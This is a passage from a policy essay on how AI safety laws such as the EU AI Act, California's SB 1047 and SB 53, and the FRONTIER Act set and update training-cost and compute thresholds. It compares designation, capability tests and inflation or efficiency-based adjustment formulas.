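**Designation by a regulator** could impose the full duties on that startup alone. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the European Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the estimated cost of training, benchmark results and the number of users. A model with at least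 10,000 registered business users counts as having a high impact on the market. V3 falls below the European compute threshold too, so the Commission would have to use designation to impose the full duties on a model like it. The list also sensibly includes cost as one piece of evidence among several.

The main objection is timing. A developer can't prepare for duties that depend on a decision nobody has made yet, and by the time officials have noticed a remarkable open model, it is on thousands of computers. In the United States, updating a definition by regulation can also take from several months to several years. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress would have to grant the power explicitly. An order naming one company might be quicker than a new rule, but the company would probably challenge it, and a developer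 with little money might close before it won.

A trigger based on tested capability would directly target the danger that concerns supporters of the risk rationale. A law could cover any model that passes a test of, say, finding and exploiting flaws in software, whatever the model cost to make. It would then cover the dangerous startup and exclude Bloomberg. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* (2025) reports part of the argument for this approach from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which warned that using compute costs to identify risky models could mislabel harmless ones and overlook smaller ones with real-world risks.

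But if the law makes every developer run the tests, the thirty-nine harmless startups must each pay $500,000 to show that they are harmless. The tests also need a finished model, as Hooker's ranking does. Bommasani and colleagues think thresholds based on evaluations are promising, but say it is still an open question which evaluations are trustworthy enough. A test that wrongly cleared the dangerous startup would be worse than no test, because the startup could advertise the result.

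*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a variant that depends on how well regulators understand a model. American chemicals law treats any substance that isn't on an official list as new and makes its manufacturer seek permission. Similarly, a law could cover models with unfamiliar abilities and stop covering them once regulators have learned what they can do. It would exempt a cheap model that closely resembled well-known ones but cover a cheap model with surprising abilities. The law would need either a designation process or its own tests to decide which models are surprising.

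**Public help with testing** deals with the cost. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the June 2026 draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, evaluate AI systems. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government scale. The draft's summary mentions no money reserved for small developers, and the centre would have plenty of other work. Still, testing all forty startups would take a fifth of one year's budget. The FRONTIER Act has no similar section, according to the summary of that bill from Trahan's office.

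The objection is that taxpayers would be subsidising companies that may be building something dangerous. A chemical plant has to pay for its own inspections, and free tests could encourage more people to train models they can't afford to make safe. I think this objection is weaker for testing than for most subsidies. The startup gets its paperwork done, but the government also learns which of the forty startups has the dangerous model, and in the example that knowledge is worth more than twice what the tests cost. The objection is much stronger against paying to guard or fix the dangerous model. If the startup can't afford to do that, the government could buy the model, lend the money or order the company not to release it. Only the order would cost the public almost nothing, and it would need a law that applies to the startup.

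## How each rationale would change the dollar figure over time

The cost of building a given model changes every year, so a threshold that serves its purpose when enacted may no longer do so two years later. If a law set a training-cost threshold of $100 million in 2024, the right figure for 2026 would depend on whether the threshold was meant to identify dangerous models or developers able to comply.

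### Three ways to update $100 million

If it marked the cost of a dangerous capability, the threshold should fall as that capability gets cheaper:

new figure = old figure ÷ (yearly fall in the capability's cost)^years

If the cost falls threefold each year, the 2026 figure is $100 million ÷ 3², or about $11 million.

If it marked the most advanced models, the threshold should rise with the cost of the leading training runs:

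new figure = old figure × (yearly growth in leading training costs)^years

If those costs grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, the 2026 figure is about $576 million. This is also a version of the risk rationale. Heim and Koessler think models beyond the current frontier are the most important to cover, because they may have dangerous abilities that nobody can predict.

If it marked ability to pay, the threshold should keep the same real value:

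new figure = old figure × (1 + inflation)^years

Two years of 3 percent inflation would raise a $100 million threshold to about $106 million. But inflation only approximates the change in compliance costs. A drafter could instead set the threshold where compliance costs equal 1.5 percent of spending. With illustrative compliance costs of $1.5 million a year, that threshold is $100 million. Adding a $500,000 audit would raise it to $133 million, as much as nearly ten years of 3 percent inflation would.

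A developer that spends $50 million training a model in 2026 would exceed only the threshold tied to capability. One that spends $300 million would also exceed the inflation-adjusted threshold, but not the one tied to leading training costs.

### How fast a capability gets cheaper

The threefold rate matches a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that covers only pre-training. More recent estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's own view, includes a guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year once post-training is included. The 80 percent range is twofold to fiftyfold.

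A dollar threshold needs a second correction because chips improve too. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Combined with a tenfold annual fall in the compute needed, this cuts the cost of a capability about 15-fold a year (10 × 1.49), so the $100 million threshold becomes about $450,000 after two years. It becomes $11 million again at the slow end of the author's range and $18,000 at the fast end. Rental prices can also rise for a while. With H100 rents up 35 percent during 2026, a tenfold fall in compute would have cut the cost of a run on those chips only about sevenfold.

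Some estimates lie outside even this range. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months, which gives $35 million before accounting for cheaper chips. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives $28,000 on the same basis. Its rate measures how quickly developers match a capability that someone else has already reached. That is the right measure if the threshold is meant to cover those developers, but the 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability.

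The data behind all these rates are thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that comparing individual models can mislead. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Projecting that one-month reduction over a year gives a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, which would lower a $100 million threshold to 41 cents.

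Even if an estimate of how fast compute needs fall is correct, the total cost of developing a model may fall more slowly. DeepSeek released V3 almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, and a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency over that time would imply a million-fold saving in compute. The Epoch AI post's author doubts that better algorithms explain all of that, and thinks better training data explains much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on good data. A developer that replaces computing with data has a lower training cost, as SB 1047 would have measured it, without spending less overall. A threshold that counts only computing would therefore have to fall faster than one that counts all spending.

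Algorithmic progress may also save small developers less compute than it saves large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The paper argues that much of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from a few such changes, which save more compute as runs get bigger. If so, a rate measured at the frontier overstates how quickly developers with small budgets catch up. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolated to 10^23, still a thousand times below the American compute threshold.

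A capability that gets cheaper may also get less dangerous, for instance because software companies have fixed the flaws that an older model could find. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of efficiency gains as the upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. If society learns each year to cope with models that would have cost five times as much to train, and training costs fall 15-fold a year, the threshold should fall only threefold a year (15 ÷ 5), to $11 million in 2026. If society learns to cope with models 15 times as costly, the threshold should stay at $100 million.

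The price of using a capability is falling, as well as the price of building it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. At that rate, a task that cost an attacker $1,000 in 2024 would cost $10 to $40 in 2026. A threshold based on training cost does not account for that change.

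### What the leading models cost

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year, which would raise the $100 million figure to about $1.2 billion in two years. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the cost of the most expensive training run to date, which has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. That is about twofold a year, which would raise the figure to $400 million over the same period.

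| What $100 million marked in 2024 | Illustrative rate | 2026 figure | Other estimates | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed capability | Cost falls 3 times a year | $11 million | Falls 15 times a year (range 3 to 75) | $450,000 (range $11 million to $18,000) |
| The most advanced models | Cost grows 2.4 times a year | $576 million | Grows 2 to 3.5 times a year | $400 million to $1.2 billion |
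| Ability to pay | 3 percent inflation | $106 million | 2 to 5 percent inflation | $104 million to $110 million |

At the illustrative rates, the two risk-based figures are about 50 times apart. If one falls 15-fold and the other grows 3.5-fold, they are about 2,700 times apart. The figure based on ability to pay hardly changes.

A statute can adjust automatically for inflation more easily than for risk, partly because governments publish price indexes. A developer can look up the new threshold in January. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that moves automatically with the most advanced models, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest training run so far. If that threshold were in dollars, a developer would need to know what its rivals had spent, which they often keep secret. Legislators would also have to decide whether the threshold can fall. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with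 less compute than GPT-4.5, so a threshold tied to the newest leading model might have fallen in 2025, while one tied to the largest run so far would have stayed the same.

### The update rules in the laws

Some of the rules below apply to compute instead of dollars, but the same three purposes are possible.

| Rule | Criterion for updating | What it implies the threshold marks |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, dollar figures | California consumer prices | Ability to pay |
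| SB 1047, compute figures | Models that pose a significant risk of critical harm | A fixed level of danger |
| SB 53, "frontier model" and "frontier developer" | Models and developers at the frontier | The most advanced models |
| SB 53, "large frontier developer" | "Well-resourced" developers | Ability to pay |
| FRONTIER Act, all figures | Activities that present catastrophic risk, but increases only | A fixed level of danger, in the criterion |
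| EU AI Act, compute figure | "State of the art", given better algorithms and hardware | Mixed |
| Executive Order 14110, compute figures | "As needed" | Nothing in particular |

SB 1047's dollar figures could change only with inflation. SB 53's figures stay the same until the Legislature acts on the Department of Technology's annual recommendations. The criterion for "frontier model" moves with the leading models. If the department measured the frontier by compute, which Epoch AI says is growing fivefold a year for leading language models, two years of growth would raise the threshold from 10^26 operations to 2.5 × 10^27. The law would then no longer cover a company whose model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, although the model would be just as capable as before.

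This fits poorly with the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which, like the FRONTIER Act's, describes a fixed amount of harm. In the findings of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, legislators accept that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. They also state that they aim to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. So SB 53 treats the exemption of these companies as a choice to revisit, but gives the department no criterion for ending it.

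The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, requires the Under Secretary to consider three changes that closely match the formulas: better algorithms and hardware, the cost of developing models, and inflation. She may only raise the figures, so better algorithms and hardware can at most give her a reason to refuse an increase. Development costs and inflation can justify increases, though an increase to match leading developers' spending would also fit the criterion badly.

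The bill's top tier starts at $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that presumably includes the cost of serving customers, which wouldn't all count. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so a threshold meant to single out the leaders would have to rise from $10 billion to between $90 billion and $160 billion in two years. Adjusting it for inflation would raise it only to $10.6 billion. If the Under Secretary chose the larger increase, companies spending tens of billions of dollars would no longer need a licensed assessor, which would be hard to defend as a judgment about danger.

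The European rule mixes the purposes in one sentence. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold that marks a fixed danger, while keeping up with the state of the art is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware efficiency is a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips don't make a model trained with 10^25 operations more dangerous. They only let more developers afford one, which would be a reason to raise the threshold if the aim were to spare those developers. With a dollar threshold, hardware efficiency does affect danger directly, since the same money buys a more capable model.

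### When the threshold reaches universities and hobbyists

A threshold that follows a fixed capability will eventually cover people legislators did not have in mind. If the cost of reaching that capability falls 15-fold a year, a $100 million threshold becomes $10,000 in about three and a half years. If the cost falls threefold a year, the same drop takes a little over eight years. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and says that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible by then.

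A falling threshold would cover universities before hobbyists. If it fell tenfold each year to match the fall in compute, a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024 would be 10^24 in 2026, low enough to cover both DeepSeek's V3 and the Swiss universities' Apertus. V3 was the basis for one of the most capable models of early 2025, so covering it makes sense under the risk rationale. The case for covering Apertus is weaker. The formula assumes that every developer has the best methods available. The Epoch AI post calls that assumption clearly false, although its author made a similar one in an earlier paper. A falling threshold will therefore cover many developers whose models are well short of the capability it was meant to track.

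A $450,000 threshold would also cover developers whose training budgets are less than a third of the illustrative $1.5 million compliance cost. Under the capacity rationale, everyone near that line should be exempt. Under the risk rationale, they should be covered regardless of their finances, because they can build models that a legislature in 2024 thought worth regulating. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the same efficiency gains are an argument both for lowering a threshold and for raising it. They add that regulators who raise it to reduce the burden accept more risk for everyone else.

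One reply is that a capability will often be harmless, or at least unavoidable, by the time hobbyists can build it. As with copies of open models, this is a good reason not to pursue every hobbyist who spends $18,000 matching a 2024 model. That reason doesn't apply to a capability that the leading companies have kept off the public internet because it is dangerous.

The usual response is a separate size test, as in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, though none of the three lowers its compute threshold automatically. If the compute threshold fell as dangerous capabilities came to need less compute, and a revenue or funding threshold rose with inflation, the Swiss universities might have to publish a basic report and report accidents, while a developer backed by a hedge fund would also need a safety framework.

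A size test works better for universities than for hobbyists. The basic report costs perhaps $2,000 in legal time, which is trivial for a university but a fifth of a hobbyist's $10,000 training budget. If thousands of hobbyists filed reports, a regulator would have to read them all to find the few that mattered. A ban on knowingly releasing a dangerous model could still apply at any budget, but a hobbyist who has run no tests may not know that a model is dangerous.
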